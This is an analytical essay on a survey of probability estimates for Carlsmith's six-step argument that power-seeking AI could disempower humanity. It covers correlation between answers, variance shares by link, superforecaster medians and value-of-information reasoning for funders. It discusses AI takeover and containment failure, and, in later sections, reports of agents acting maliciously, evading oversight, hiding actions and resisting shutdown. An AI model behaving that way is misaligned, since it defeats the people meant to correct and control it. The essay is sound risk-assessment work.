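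The arithmetic mean is higher in the second row because of covariance. With six links, the identity applies each time a link is added, which adds the covariance between the new link and the product of the earlier ones. The total effect here is positive, so people who gave high answers to some links tended to give high answers to others.

The geometric means differ for another reason. Correlation would not affect a geometric mean of probabilities, just as merging links doesn't, but it does affect a geometric mean of odds, because the odds of a likely event are much larger than its probability. Bjorn's 94 percent, for instance, corresponds to odds of about 16. Keeping each person's answers together tends to produce more of these high totals.

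Missing answers affect both comparisons. Some respondents skipped questions, and Bates pointed out that the two methods would not match exactly even without any correlation. The simulation draws from the people who answered. To calculate individual products, an analyst has to either leave out anyone who skipped a question or fill in the missing answer, and a spreadsheet that ignores blank cells in effect treats them as 100 percent. Bates did not explain how the spreadsheet handled blank cells.

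Bates concluded that correlation might be lowering the result by "about 50%, give or take". When people's estimates differ by orders of magnitude, an effect of that size is not obviously negligible, but it doesn't obviously invalidate the result either. It would have mattered for the prize, however, because the arithmetic mean of respondents' own products is slightly above the Future Fund's 15 percent, while the mean of the synthetic estimates is well below it. The geometric mean is under 3 percent for both sets.

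The 17.3 percent average is imprecise because it comes from only 42 people. One respondent whose product is 90 percent adds more than two percentage points to it, so a few consistent pessimists could account for much of the gap. An analyst could check this by repeatedly shuffling the answers to each question among the respondents and counting how often the resulting products average 17.3 percent or more.

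### The correlation table

Bates also published a table of correlations between each pair of links, highlighting those with a p-value below 0.05. This means that unrelated answers would produce a correlation at least that strong less than one time in twenty. There were more correlations than chance would explain, mostly involving the alignment link, and more of them were positive than negative. Bates accepted this as some evidence of a general factor of optimism.

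Bates nevertheless thought independence was a reasonable assumption. Low estimates remained common when the essay merged six steps into four, so Bates expected the pattern to hold even if one or two links largely duplicated others. Bates also knew of no strong theoretical argument that any particular links must be correlated. People had suggested, however, that if AI proves more revolutionary than we expect, there may be a stronger incentive to deploy it, more temptation to give it access to powerful resources and less chance of stopping it.

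The shortened chain is only a partial test, because it keeps each person's answers together within a merged step but still draws the four steps separately. The table can also miss weak correlations. With 42 respondents, a correlation must be about 0.3 to be significant at the 0.05 level, and the six links form 15 pairs whose effects add up. If, for illustration, every link averaged 68 percent with a standard deviation of 27 points, a correlation of 0.3 between every pair would raise the mean joint probability from about 10 to about 17 percent. Correlations the table can barely detect could therefore produce a gap as large as the one in the survey.

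General optimism need not push every answer in the same direction. An optimist about people would think deliberate misuse unlikely, which raises the product, but would also give low numbers to the other links, which lowers it. This negative correlation would partly offset the positive correlations elsewhere.

Another reader objected that Bates should have calculated the correlations on logarithms, because the model multiplies probabilities. Raising one probability from 1 to 10 percent makes the product ten times larger, while raising it from 90 to 99 percent, also nine points, makes the product only a tenth larger. Logarithms therefore better show whether very low answers come from the same people, which affects how many synthetic estimates are tiny. The ordinary covariance is the right measure for the arithmetic mean.

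The reader suspected that a few optimists had too much influence, and had noticed that two of the three lowest numbers from Carlsmith's reviewers came from one person. Bates replied with a count of low answers in the survey. The last column below shows what to expect if the same 19 low answers were scattered at random, assuming everyone answered all six questions.

| Answers below 10% from one person | Respondents | Expected at random |
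|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 26 |
| One | 5 | 13 |
| Two | 2 | 3 |
| Three or four | 3 | 0.3 |

Bates saw some sign of correlated optimism, but not enough to change the conclusion. The low answers are quite strongly clustered, though. Ten of the 42 respondents, or 24 percent, gave at least one answer below 10 percent, whereas about 38 percent of random mixtures would contain one. Mixing spreads a few people's low answers over many more estimates, which helps make low-risk worlds look common.

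The commenter who invented Aida and Bjorn found the correlation table reassuring, but asked how much of the variation in log odds a single component could explain. The answer would show how far the respondents differed along a single scale from optimism to pessimism, even if no two links were strongly correlated. Bates did not give a figure.

### Reasoning errors or real information

The reader who proposed comparing synthetic and individual estimates did not assume that the individual ones were better. Mixing gives an analyst many more combinations and could be useful if the correlations mainly reflect mistakes, but it loses information if they reflect how the world works.

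Both explanations are plausible. A respondent might expect AI to improve very quickly, leaving little time to test systems before deployment or to contain them afterwards. That respondent could consistently give high answers for both links. Another respondent might think alignment is easy and fail to set that belief aside when answering the containment question, which is conditional on alignment being hard. That person's two low answers would count the same optimism twice.

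Mixing is a poor remedy for the second person's mistake. It separates the two low answers but leaves the mistaken containment answer in the pool, where it can enter a chain made mostly from other people's numbers. Asking the respondent to reconsider the containment question would be better. The extra combinations also don't add evidence, though they make better use of the sample if the answers are independent, because each link's average then draws on everyone who answered that question.

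### Keeping the connection in the simulation

The simplest remedy is to sample one respondent at a time and use all six of that person's answers, instead of sampling each answer separately. This preserves any relationships between the answers without requiring anyone to estimate a correlation. However, the method can produce only 42 different results, handles missing answers poorly, and excludes the possibility that one respondent is right about alignment and another about containment.

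*Discussion*, a chapter of Meyer's thesis on extracting risk models from text, lists several alternatives. An analyst could add the shared cause to the network as its own node. In Meyer's example, the culture of AI research influences both progress in capabilities and investment in safety. The simulation would first draw a culture, then draw values for both from probability tables conditioned on that culture.

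Someone who can't name the shared cause could use a copula, a function that describes how quantities move together separately from how each one varies. For the Carlsmith model, a common version would work like this:

1. Choose a correlation for each pair of links.
2. Draw six numbers from normal distributions with those correlations.
3. Convert each number into a percentile. A number at the middle of its normal distribution becomes the 50th percentile.
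4. For each link, take the answer at that percentile. The 80th percentile for containment is the answer that 80 percent of respondents did not exceed.
5. Multiply the six answers and repeat.

The copula leaves each link's distribution unchanged and affects only which answers appear together. If all the correlations are zero, the method gives the same results as Bates's separate draws. If they are all 1, each draw uses a single percentile for all the links.

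In the example of Aida and Bjorn, percentiles below 50 give Aida's answer and those above 50 give Bjorn's. If every pair of links has a correlation of 0.5, the number of Bjorn's answers is equally likely to be anything from zero to six.

| Correlation between links | Mean joint probability | Share of estimates below 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 71% |
| 1 | 47% | 50% |

This falls between treating each forecaster as entirely right or wrong and treating their answers as unrelated. If Bjorn turns out to be wrong about one step, it is sensible to trust him somewhat less about the rest, and the commenter had guessed that some copula would model this response.

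The method still needs 15 correlations for six links, and 42 respondents are too few to estimate them precisely. The choice of copula also matters. One based on normal distributions rarely gives several links extreme values together unless the correlations are very strong, so it may produce too few of the consistently pessimistic estimates that contribute most to the mean.

Meyer also suggests calculating results under different correlation assumptions and reporting the bounds, or building separate models with different correlations and combining them. In the two-link example, the bounds on the mean are 9 and 41 percent, and the mean is 25 percent if the links are independent.

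## Which links carry most of the spread

People disagree much more about some links than others. Among the nine of Carlsmith's reviewers who gave definite numbers for the whole chain, estimates range from 50 to 98 percent for the last link, whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, and from 0.5 to 95 percent for the containment link. Settling the disagreement about containment would therefore narrow the spread in the joint probability much more than settling the one about the last link.

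### Turning the product into a sum

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors:

log(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₆) = log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*₆

Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. When quantities are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Each link's share of the spread is therefore its variance divided by the total.

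In base-10 logarithms, probabilities of 1, 10 and 100 percent become −2, −1 and 0. Suppose one link is equally likely to be 1 or 100 percent and another is equally likely to be 10 or 100 percent. On this scale, the first has a variance of 1 and the second 0.25, so the first accounts for 80 percent of the spread.

### Carlsmith's reviewers

The following calculation is new to this report, not taken from Carlsmith or the MTAIR team. It uses only the nine complete sets of answers in the published table of reviews, most of which date from 2021 and 2022. It excludes the other three reviewers because Soares used his own premises, David Wallace gave no number for the last link, and an anonymous computer scientist skipped one link and gave only upper or lower limits for several others.

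For the containment link, the arithmetic goes like this:

1. The nine answers are 0.5, 20, 30, 50, 50, 64, 80, 90 and 95 percent.
2. Their logarithms run from −2.30 to −0.02 and average −0.50.
3. Thorstad's answer of 0.5 percent is 1.80 below that average, which gives a squared distance of 3.25. The squared distances of the other eight answers add up to only 0.80.
4. The total, 4.05, divided by eight (one less than the number of answers, as is usual for a sample) gives a variance of 0.507.

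| Link | Lowest and highest answers | Variance of the logarithm | Share of the total | Share without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 25% and 90% | 0.037 | 2% | 15% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 20% and 90% | 0.044 | 3% | 4% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 0.1% and 80% | 0.876 | 56% | 22% |
| 4. Damaging power-seeking | 10% and 90% | 0.093 | 6% | 36% |
| 5. Containment fails | 0.5% and 95% | 0.507 | 32% | 21% |
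| 6. Existential catastrophe | 50% and 98% | 0.010 | 1% | 4% |

(The last column adds up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding.)

Alignment difficulty and containment together account for 88 percent of the spread, but most of that comes from one person, Thorstad. Excluding Thorstad reduces the total variance from 1.57 to 0.28 and makes damaging power-seeking the largest contributor. That result also depends on one person, an anonymous software engineer who gave that link 10 percent, expecting warning shots and feedback to prevent large failures. If the engineer is excluded too, alignment difficulty and containment are again the largest contributors, with 32 and 29 percent.

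Nine people are too few to rank the links firmly, but containment comes second in the first and third versions and third in the second. In the third version, it is almost level with the top link.

The shares also assume that the links vary independently, which they don't. The logarithms of the reviewers' products have a variance of 3.65, more than twice the sum of the six links' variances. The difference comes from reviewers who give low answers to several links, and this method can't assign it to any single link.

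### The ranking on plain probabilities

Logarithms give a lot of weight to very low answers. A drop from 1 percent to 0.1 percent counts as much as a drop from 100 percent to 10 percent. On the ordinary scale, the first drop is less than one percentage point and the second is 90, so the ranking of the links may depend on which scale the analyst uses.

The variance of a product of independent quantities is

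Var(*p*₁ × … × *p*₆) = (*m*₁² + *v*₁) × … × (*m*₆² + *v*₆) − *m*₁² × … × *m*₆²

where *m* is the mean of each link and *v* is its variance. To see how much a link matters, an analyst can set its variance to zero, as if everyone had agreed on the average answer, and calculate the total again. The table does this for the same nine reviewers.

| Link | Standard deviation, in percentage points | Fall in the variance of the joint probability if everyone agreed on the link |
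|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 22 | 17% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 23 | 17% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 29 | 35% |
| 4. Damaging power-seeking | 28 | 29% |
| 5. Containment fails | 32 | 41% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 17 | 6% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because each link's effect grows with the probabilities of the others. Disagreement about containment, for example, changes the joint probability more when the other five links have high probabilities than when one of them is close to zero.

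Containment now comes first and alignment difficulty second. The differences are much smaller, since Thorstad's 0.1 percent is not very far from Garfinkel's 15 percent on this scale. Without Thorstad's estimates, containment still leads, but only just ahead of damaging power-seeking.

The right scale depends on the purpose. Logarithms suit Bates's question of how many estimates fall below 3 percent, because very low answers produce most of those estimates. The MTAIR researchers prefer the arithmetic mean, which depends heavily on the high estimates. The plain scale, where containment matters most, is more relevant for anyone who shares their view.

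### Superforecasters disagree about different links

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put Carlsmith's six questions to 21 superforecasters in September 2022. Nineteen of them gave every link a probability above zero, so the same calculation with logarithms works on their answers.

Damaging power-seeking accounts for 52 percent of the spread in the superforecasters' answers, containment for 21 percent and the last link for 18 percent. Alignment difficulty, which had the largest share among the reviewers at 56 percent, accounts for only 4 percent. Again, one person's answer makes a large difference. One superforecaster gave damaging power-seeking a probability of 0.001 percent. Without that answer, damaging power-seeking and containment each account for 30 percent of the spread, and the last link for 27 percent.

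Containment's share is probably too low here, because one of the two excluded superforecasters answered 0.0 percent on that link. Zero has no logarithm, and replacing it with any tiny number would increase the variance.

The superforecasters first answered alone, then discussed the questions with others on a shared platform and gave final answers in May 2023. Comparing the medians with Carlsmith's numbers shows where the two sides disagree.

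| Link | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Damaging power-seeking | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| **Product of the first four** | **13.5%** | **8.6%** | **10.4%** |
| 5. Containment fails | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
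| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| **Product of all six** | **5.1%** | **0.9%** | **0.2%** |

By May 2023 the superforecasters nearly agreed with Carlsmith about the chance that misaligned AI would do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, although they gave higher probabilities than he did for the first three links and a much lower one for the fourth. Almost all the remaining disagreement is about whether damage on that scale would end in an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's numbers imply a 38 percent chance that it would, and the superforecasters' numbers imply 2 percent.

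The product of the superforecasters' medians is somewhat misleading, because they put the total at 1 percent when asked for it directly. That is still well below Carlsmith's 5 percent.

Carlsmith did not change his view much in response, because he found the written arguments mostly unpersuasive and was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions so far in the future. He also thought the last link was largely an ethical question, on which a good forecasting record gives nobody special authority. Aschenbrenner, one of the reviewers, had given that link only 50 percent, partly because AI systems that escaped correction might have better values than humans. More evidence about AI would not necessarily settle that disagreement.

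### The MTAIR curves

The MTAIR researchers plotted a cumulative curve for each link, fitted to the answers of the reviewers they selected. The curve's height at 40 percent, for example, is the share of experts who would give 40 percent or less. For the first link, on when APS systems become feasible, the curve is almost a straight diagonal, so low, middling and high answers are about equally common. For the last link, the curve stays low until close to 100 percent and then rises steeply, because nearly all the selected reviewers thought permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

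The first link accounts for only 2 percent of the reviewers' spread on the logarithmic scale, even though its diagonal looks like the greatest possible disagreement. If answers are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, nine in ten are above 10 percent, so few are low enough to shrink the joint probability by more than a factor of ten. The logarithms of evenly spread answers have a variance of about 0.19, compared with 0.51 for the reviewers' answers on containment.

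The reviewers nearly agree on the last link, but the superforecasters' answers to the same question range from 0.1 to 100 percent.

### How Bates looked for the decisive link

Bates compared two groups of synthetic estimates from the survey, those with a risk below 3 percent and those above 35 percent. For each link, the essay plots one curve for the answers that went into the low-risk estimates and another for the answers that went into the high-risk ones. The curves for incentives overlap almost completely, so knowing the answer to that link barely helps to tell the two groups apart.

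The curves for alignment difficulty differ between low-risk and high-risk estimates. Many low-risk estimates include an answer of 20 percent or less on that link, but no high-risk estimate can, because a product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor. This method therefore picks out links that received many low answers, much as the logarithmic calculation does.

Bates concluded that the most informative links were deliberate misuse, with a dividing line at about 60 percent, and containment, with one at about 50 percent. The essay describes the misuse link as the chance that somebody orders an AI to end humanity, but in the survey it is the chance that nobody does. A low value therefore means misuse is likely, and it makes an estimate look "safe" because misuse doesn't count as AI escaping control. Bates recognised that such a world would hardly be safe and told funders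 to concentrate on containment.

The essay's opening summary says the best early way to tell a low-risk world from a high-risk one is to find out whether humanity could stop an AI with substantial resources from taking over. The conclusion repeats this recommendation almost word for word, but the question becomes whether alignment turns out to be easy. Bates's discussion of the curves supports the summary, so the summary's version better reflects the survey results.

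Bates also said that we would very likely live in a low-risk world if people had at least about a 60 percent chance of containing a hostile AI, which seems too strong. With the other five links at the survey's pooled values, a 40 percent chance that containment fails still gives a total risk of 13 percent. The chance of failure would have to drop to about 9 percent to bring the total below 3 percent. More of the synthetic estimates fall below 3 percent because they often include a low answer on another link too.

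The curves are easy to misread, as Bates warned, because the two groups differ greatly in size. About 51 percent of the estimates are in the low-risk group, below 3 percent, and only 7.6 percent are in the high-risk group, above 35 percent. Even if a particular answer on containment is three times as common among the high-risk estimates as among the low-risk ones, an estimate containing that answer is more than twice as likely to come from the low-risk group as from the high-risk group.

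### Experts and non-experts

Taking logarithms also makes it possible to divide the gap between the self-described experts' pooled estimates and the full group's among the six links. Containment accounts for 62 percent of the gap and deliberate misuse for 23 percent, while the other four links contribute little.

The full group includes the experts, so experts and non-experts differ by more than that gap. If everyone answered the containment question, the 28 non-experts' pooled answer must have been about 46 percent, which means they saw roughly even odds that people could stop a misbehaving AI. Experts put the chance that people would fail at about three in four.

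The survey asked everybody only once, so it can't show whether people become more pessimistic about containment as they learn more. Bates suggested that people who already find AI very worrying are more likely to spend the time it takes to become experts, which would produce the same pattern.

### Removing the extreme answers

A reader asked Bates how much the results depended on outliers. The reader pointed to Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters who had dropped the highest and lowest of their seven forecasts at each step of a recent estimate of the risk of nuclear war. Dropping extreme answers seemed more justified in an open survey, where some respondents might have given the questions little thought or found it hard to express their views as probabilities.

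Random mixing makes outliers matter more. If one of 42 people gives very low answers on three links, that person provides 2.4 percent of the individual products, but about 7 percent of the synthetic estimates would contain at least one of those answers.

Bates reran the simulation without the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, about four from each end. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6 to around 7 percent. Far fewer estimates were extremely low, and most of those that moved ended up closer to the new average. Low-risk estimates were still more common than high-risk ones, but containment was the only link whose answers still differed by a factor of ten or more. The argument borrowed from the Fermi paradox needs several links with that much uncertainty, so Bates accepted that it no longer really applied.

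Doubts about whether an AI could overpower humanity were more widely shared than doubts about the other five links. If only three or four people had given low answers on containment, the trimming would have removed them all, as it apparently did on the other links.

Bates was not sure the trimming was justified, because it assumes that we know each of the other links to within a factor of ten. The reader thought we more or less did, and noted that anyone who could convincingly put one of Carlsmith's links below 10 percent, without raising the others, would probably win the Future Fund's main prize. Bates replied that a cancer trial may suggest a drug works 50 percent better than its rivals, while the range of plausible results still includes no benefit. Bates thought it would be odd to claim that we understand nearly every link in an argument about future AI better than we understand a drug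 that has been through a clinical trial.

The survey measured only disagreement, though that is a fair point about how uncertain each of us should be. The trimming removed a few people's best guesses, which should count if those people had good reasons for them.

### Newer evidence on the first four links

All of these rankings use opinions from 2021 to 2023, and AI has changed a good deal since then. Some of the disagreement may have disappeared, more for some links than for others.

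Progress in AI capabilities affects the first link most directly. Fast progress should raise the lowest estimates most, such as Wallace's 10 percent or Aschenbrenner's 25 percent, because people near 90 percent have little room to go higher. The superforecasters' median had already risen from 67.5 to 80 percent by May 2023, although discussion and new participants may explain part of the increase.

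It is harder to say how much further the link has narrowed, because most measurements of progress don't test for the abilities in Carlsmith's definition. The PIBBSS fellows who discussed the MTAIR model thought it would be hard to adapt AGI forecasts to APS systems. A system might match humans at everything that takes less than a minute of thought and still be unable to plan far enough ahead to gain power. The definitions clearly affected the superforecasters' estimates, which were 80 percent for APS systems being feasible by 2070 but only 40 percent for AGI existing by then.

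Long-term planning is one of the abilities AI still lacks as of 2026. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment of advanced AI, found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. For that to happen, Axios adds, AI would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

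Even complete agreement on the first link would shrink the reviewers' spread on the logarithmic scale by only about 2 percent.

The second link was already among the less disputed ones. Several reviewers gave it 50 percent or less. Developers now build agents that act on their own, which is some evidence that they see value in more than specialised tools.

AI agents have also provided evidence on misaligned behaviour. Axios describes recent cases in which agents acted autonomously and maliciously, and compares these agents to the rogue ones that people fear could lead to disaster. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument for such risk into four parts: AI becomes capable enough to be dangerous, some of it develops misaligned goals, some of that AI seeks power, and this disempowers humanity. Unauthorised actions by agents bear mainly on the second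 and third parts, which roughly match Carlsmith's third and fourth links.

The incidents should make very low answers on the third link harder to defend. If safe systems were almost as easy to build as unsafe ones, developers would presumably have prevented them. But the incidents don't show how much harder safe systems are to build, since a developer might have been careless about a problem that was easy to fix. An agent may also do something malicious to finish an assigned task, without seeking power in Carlsmith's sense.

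The fourth link requires misbehaviour that causes at least a trillion dollars of damage, and no AI incident has come anywhere near that. Small incidents could make a large one less likely if they prompt developers and governments to take more care. This possibility was the main reason for the anonymous engineer's estimate of 10 percent. It is also why two people could read about the same incident and move their estimates in opposite directions.

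### Why so little of it bears on containment

The containment link is conditional on AI systems having already done enormous damage. Nobody has seen that happen, and if Axios's list is right, today's systems lack most of the abilities that would make them hard to stop. Stopping one of them is therefore weak evidence about whether people could stop a much more capable system.

A made-up example shows why regaining control of today's systems is weak evidence that future systems will be easy to contain. Suppose future systems will be either easy or very hard to contain, and we think both are equally likely. People regain control of today's systems 99.9 percent of the time in the first case and 99 percent in the second. If we then see people regain control in ten incidents in a row, the probability that future systems will be easy to contain rises only from 50 to 52 percent.

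A failure would be more informative because, although unlikely in both cases, it would be ten times as likely in the second. A single failure would lower that probability from 50 to about 9 percent. But the example assumes that trouble with today's systems is a good guide to trouble with later ones, and people who disagree about containment may also disagree about that.

Axios mentions kill switches and other safeguards against rogue agents, as well as a RAND report that outlines nine ways to reduce the risk. But a forecaster can't tell from a list of safeguards how likely they are to work against a system that can hide what it is doing and resist being shut down.

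This link is hard to settle because the reviewers disagree mostly about conditions that don't exist yet. Aschenbrenner gave it 20 percent because he expected no single system to dominate, and thought people would have better cybersecurity, control over computing power and help from other AI systems. He made exceptions for a sudden leap in capabilities and for deception by many systems at once. Kokotajlo gave it 95 percent and thought optimists relied too much on warning shots, which might never come. Levinstein gave it 50 percent and wanted more attention paid to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AIs and to the advantages humans have besides intelligence.

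If evidence first narrows disagreement about the other links, containment will account for a larger share of what remains. Suppose, for illustration, that recent incidents persuaded Thorstad to raise his answer on alignment difficulty from 0.1 to 10 percent, and nobody changed any other answer. The total variance of the reviewers' logarithms would fall by about half. Alignment difficulty's share would drop from 56 to 14 percent, and containment's would rise from 32 to 63 percent.

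### Whether anyone has rerun the models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Bates's survey or the MTAIR model with answers collected in 2025 or 2026. The closest thing to an update is the superforecasters' final round in May 2023, but the MTAIR model came out before those results were public, so its built-in numbers do not include them. Users can enter newer estimates, but they would have to find or collect them.

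Meyer's AMTAIR software was used to revisit the Carlsmith model in 2025, but without new inputs. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of Meyer's thesis, explains that the probabilities come from Carlsmith's own text, so the network starts from his 2021 judgements. Because the premises are separate, an analyst could easily vary one link at a time and see how the total changes. That would show how sensitive the total is to each link, but the analyst would still need current opinions to learn how much people disagree about it.

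Bates had not expected the survey to stay in use this long. The essay says that repeating it would waste resources because the MTAIR project would soon provide much better numbers. The quantitative model that the MTAIR researchers published used the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers, most of which were at least as old as the survey.

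## Whether the spread should change decisions

In the coin bet that Rheingans-Yoo used against the geometric mean, the player has to accept or refuse at once, so only the mean matters. Funders can usually pay for research, wait for the results and then choose between several responses, which is why Bates thinks the rest of the distribution matters to them.

### The house with bad wiring

A reader of Bates's essay objected that a probability of a probability means no more than its average. Bates replied with the example of a new homeowner whose estate agent warns that houses in the area have a 10 percent chance of catching fire each year. The homeowner might buy a fire blanket, keep the exits clear and pay a high premium for very good insurance.

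Then a builder tells you that a terrible electrician called Smith built some of the houses. Each of his houses has a 50 percent chance of fire each year, and each of the others has about a 1 percent chance. For the average to be 10 percent, about 18 percent of the houses must be Smith's.

Your estimate for the coming year is still 10 percent, but the possibility that Smith built your house is a reason to change your plans. You would need to rewire a Smith house or sell it quickly, while a sound house needs hardly any precautions. The expensive insurance suits neither, so the first step is to find out who built yours.

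Knowing the spread also changes how you should react to a fire. If your house catches fire in the first year, the chance that Smith built it rises to 92 percent, and the risk for the following year rises to 46 percent. If there is no fire, the risk falls to 6 percent. Someone who had heard only the estate agent's figure might blame a fire on bad luck and expect the risk to stay at 10 percent.

This second advantage mostly disappears with AI takeover, because nobody could use a first takeover to prepare for another, and smaller incidents are weak evidence about containment.

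### What finding out is worth

The expected value of information is how much better you can expect to do by deciding after you learn something instead of before. Lumina's *Efficient estimation of the expected value of information* stresses the word "expected" because you have to average over everything you might learn.

Suppose you plan to stay for one year, a fire would cost you $100,000, and rewiring would cost $8,000. These costs are invented. Rewiring reduces the risk of fire in a Smith house to 1 percent but doesn't change the risk in a sound one. The table shows the average loss from fire plus the cost of any rewiring.

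| What you do | Cost in a Smith house | Cost in a sound house | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the wiring alone | $50,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Rewire without checking | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Find out, then rewire only if Smith built it | $9,000 | $1,000 | about $2,500 |

Without more information, rewiring is the better choice. Learning who built the house before deciding saves another $6,500 on average, so that is the most you should pay to find out. The health economist Claire Rothery describes the last step as comparing the value of the information with the cost of getting it. A $200 search of the building records would be well worth the money, but a $7,000 inspection would cost more than it saves on average.

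Information is worth paying for only if it might change what you do, so a wide spread does not guarantee that information is valuable. If rewiring cost $60,000, you would not rewire even a Smith house, so knowing who built it would be worth nothing. If rewiring cost $500, you could rewire without checking, and knowing the builder would save you only about $400. The spread is the same in every case, with risks of 1 and 50 percent.

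The inspection also has to be reliable. With rewiring back at $8,000, an inspector who identifies the builder correctly 80 percent of the time is worth about $3,700, but one who is right 55 percent of the time is worth only about $200.

In health economics, Bates's field, analysts use these methods to decide whether to pay for a new treatment or research it further. They typically work from cost-effectiveness models, which already include the available choices and the cost of each, according to *Value of Information Analysis*, a guide from ISPOR, a professional society in the field. The Carlsmith model includes neither, so it isn't enough on its own to calculate the value of information.

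An analyst who added them could rank the links by the value of learning about each one. Lumina considers this perhaps the most powerful form of sensitivity analysis. This ranking might differ from one based on each link's share of the spread, because a very uncertain link is not worth studying if no plausible answer would change anyone's plans.

### The advice to funders

Bates advised funders to prepare at least two strategies rather than a single strategy for a middling risk. In a high-risk world, people might give up much of the economic benefit of AGI to avoid losing control of it. In a low-risk world, they might treat AGI the way governments treat natural pandemics, which is to rely mostly on an honour system and commit enormous resources if an outbreak begins.

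Funders should therefore spend much more on finding out which kind of world we live in. Bates thought the answer might save us from spending trillions of dollars on protective infrastructure we don't need. The essay recommended studying the most uncertain links, especially containment. It also recommended explaining to the public why containment might be hard, because experts and non-experts disagreed about it more than about anything else. Finally, it called for more work on the structure of risk models and for funding people who collect the estimates those models need.

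Rheingans-Yoo, who worked at the FTX Foundation but was commenting in a personal capacity, said the Future Fund already used distributions extensively in its cost-benefit estimates. Bates replied that taking the distribution seriously would probably change some funding decisions more than lowering the mean risk to 3 percent would, but that a funder already doing this had probably reached the same conclusions. The fund hadn't published its estimates, so readers couldn't check how much the advice would have changed its decisions.

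Discovering that the risk is low saves the trillions only if somebody would otherwise have spent them. If funders would have built little or nothing, the information would be valuable mainly when it showed that the risk is high and they decided to build after all.

Bates also argued that many cheap ways of reducing the risk would be worth funding whether the risk was 1, 10 or 100 percent. If so, funders can pay for them without knowing which figure is right. The argument for finding out first applies to expensive measures, such as giving up much of the economic benefit of AGI.

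Choosing the pandemic strategy requires knowing more than that the total risk is low. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a dangerous system breaks out and a 4 percent chance that people then fail to contain it. The total risk is 2 percent. It is also 2 percent if a breakout has a 4 percent chance and containment fails half the time. Waiting for a breakout is reasonable in the first case, but in the second, a breakout would have a 50 percent chance of ending in takeover. Bates's simulation would count both as low-risk worlds.

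### One risk, several distributions

Rheingans-Yoo also argued that a distribution adds nothing by itself, because the same overall risk can come from many different distributions. In his example, there is a 10 percent chance of drawing a dangerous ball from a series of urns. You could get that figure in two stages, first picking an urn at random and then drawing a ball from it. The chance of a dangerous ball might be:

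- 9.9 percent in one urn and 10.1 percent in the other, with equal chances of picking either;
- 1 percent in one and 19 percent in the other, again with equal chances;
- 0.1 percent in an urn that you pick nine times in ten, and 99.1 percent in one that you pick the rest of the time.

In the third arrangement, the result is nearly certain once you have an urn, but you can still affect it if you can influence which urn you get. The next table compares two interventions, with effects chosen for illustration. One lets you choose the safer urn, and the other halves the odds of drawing a dangerous ball from whichever urn you are given.

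| Chance of a dangerous ball in each urn | Risk if you choose the safer urn | Risk if you halve the odds in both |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1% | 9.9% | 5.3% |
| 1% or 19% | 1% | 5.5% |
| 0.1% or 99.1% | 0.1% | 9.9% |

Choosing the urn almost eliminates the risk in the third arrangement but barely reduces it in the first. Halving the odds helps more in the first than in the third. The spread is useful to a funder only if the first stage covers what the intervention can't change and the second covers what it can. Rheingans-Yoo recommended dividing up the possibilities that way, estimating what the intervention would achieve in each, and averaging the results.

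Bates's survey doesn't make that distinction. Suppose a quarter of experts say there is almost no chance that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones, and the rest say it is almost certain. Rheingans-Yoo offered two readings of such a split. Alignment may simply be easy or hard, in which case research on it might achieve little either way. Or the difficulty may depend on who can build AGI. Well-resourced developers might find it trivial to add an alignment team, while poorer ones might have no such team and find the problem nearly impossible. Keeping AGI away from careless developers could then change which situation we end up in.

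The answers would look the same in both cases, so they can't show whether safety work is worthwhile. Some readers might conclude from the charts that a high chance of a low-risk world makes such work pointless, though Bates didn't claim this.

### Two people who both say 50 percent

Another reader described two respondents who might both put humanity's chance of survival at 50 percent, but for completely different reasons. The first thinks that a coin toss in 2040 will decide whether humanity survives. The second thinks there is a 50 percent chance that alignment is very easy, which would give us a 99 percent chance of survival, and a 50 percent chance that it is very hard, which would give us a 1 percent chance.

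Suppose two people both put the risk of AI takeover at 50 percent. The first thinks the outcome depends on something like a coin flip in 2040, which nobody can predict. The second thinks the risk is either 1 or 99 percent, depending on how hard alignment is, and considers the two equally likely. The second person should be eager to pay for research into how hard alignment is, because the answer would move their estimate to 1 or 99 percent. That research is of no use to the first person, because nothing learned before 2040 will reveal how the coin lands.

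Bates's method would produce the same distribution whether everyone in the survey were like the first person or like the second. Yet the chance of living in a low-risk world should be zero in one case and 50 percent in the other. The reader suspected that most real respondents were closer to the second person, which would mean single answers hide much of the uncertainty Bates wanted to study.

Disagreement can also mislead readers about whether more research would help. If half the respondents say 5 percent and half say 40, some fact might settle the matter. But they may have read the same evidence and differ only in temperament, in which case no study is likely to bring them together. A synthetic estimate of 2 percent is even harder to use, because it doesn't correspond to any particular fact a researcher could check.

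### A more modest use

Martin and colleagues of the MTAIR project gave the spread a smaller role, as a sign of how far new information might move your estimate. In the house example, before you check the records, there is an 18 percent chance that your estimate will rise to 50 percent and an 82 percent chance that it will fall to 1 percent. These possible estimates must average out to your current one, about 10 percent, because if you expected research to lower your estimate on average, you should already have lowered it.

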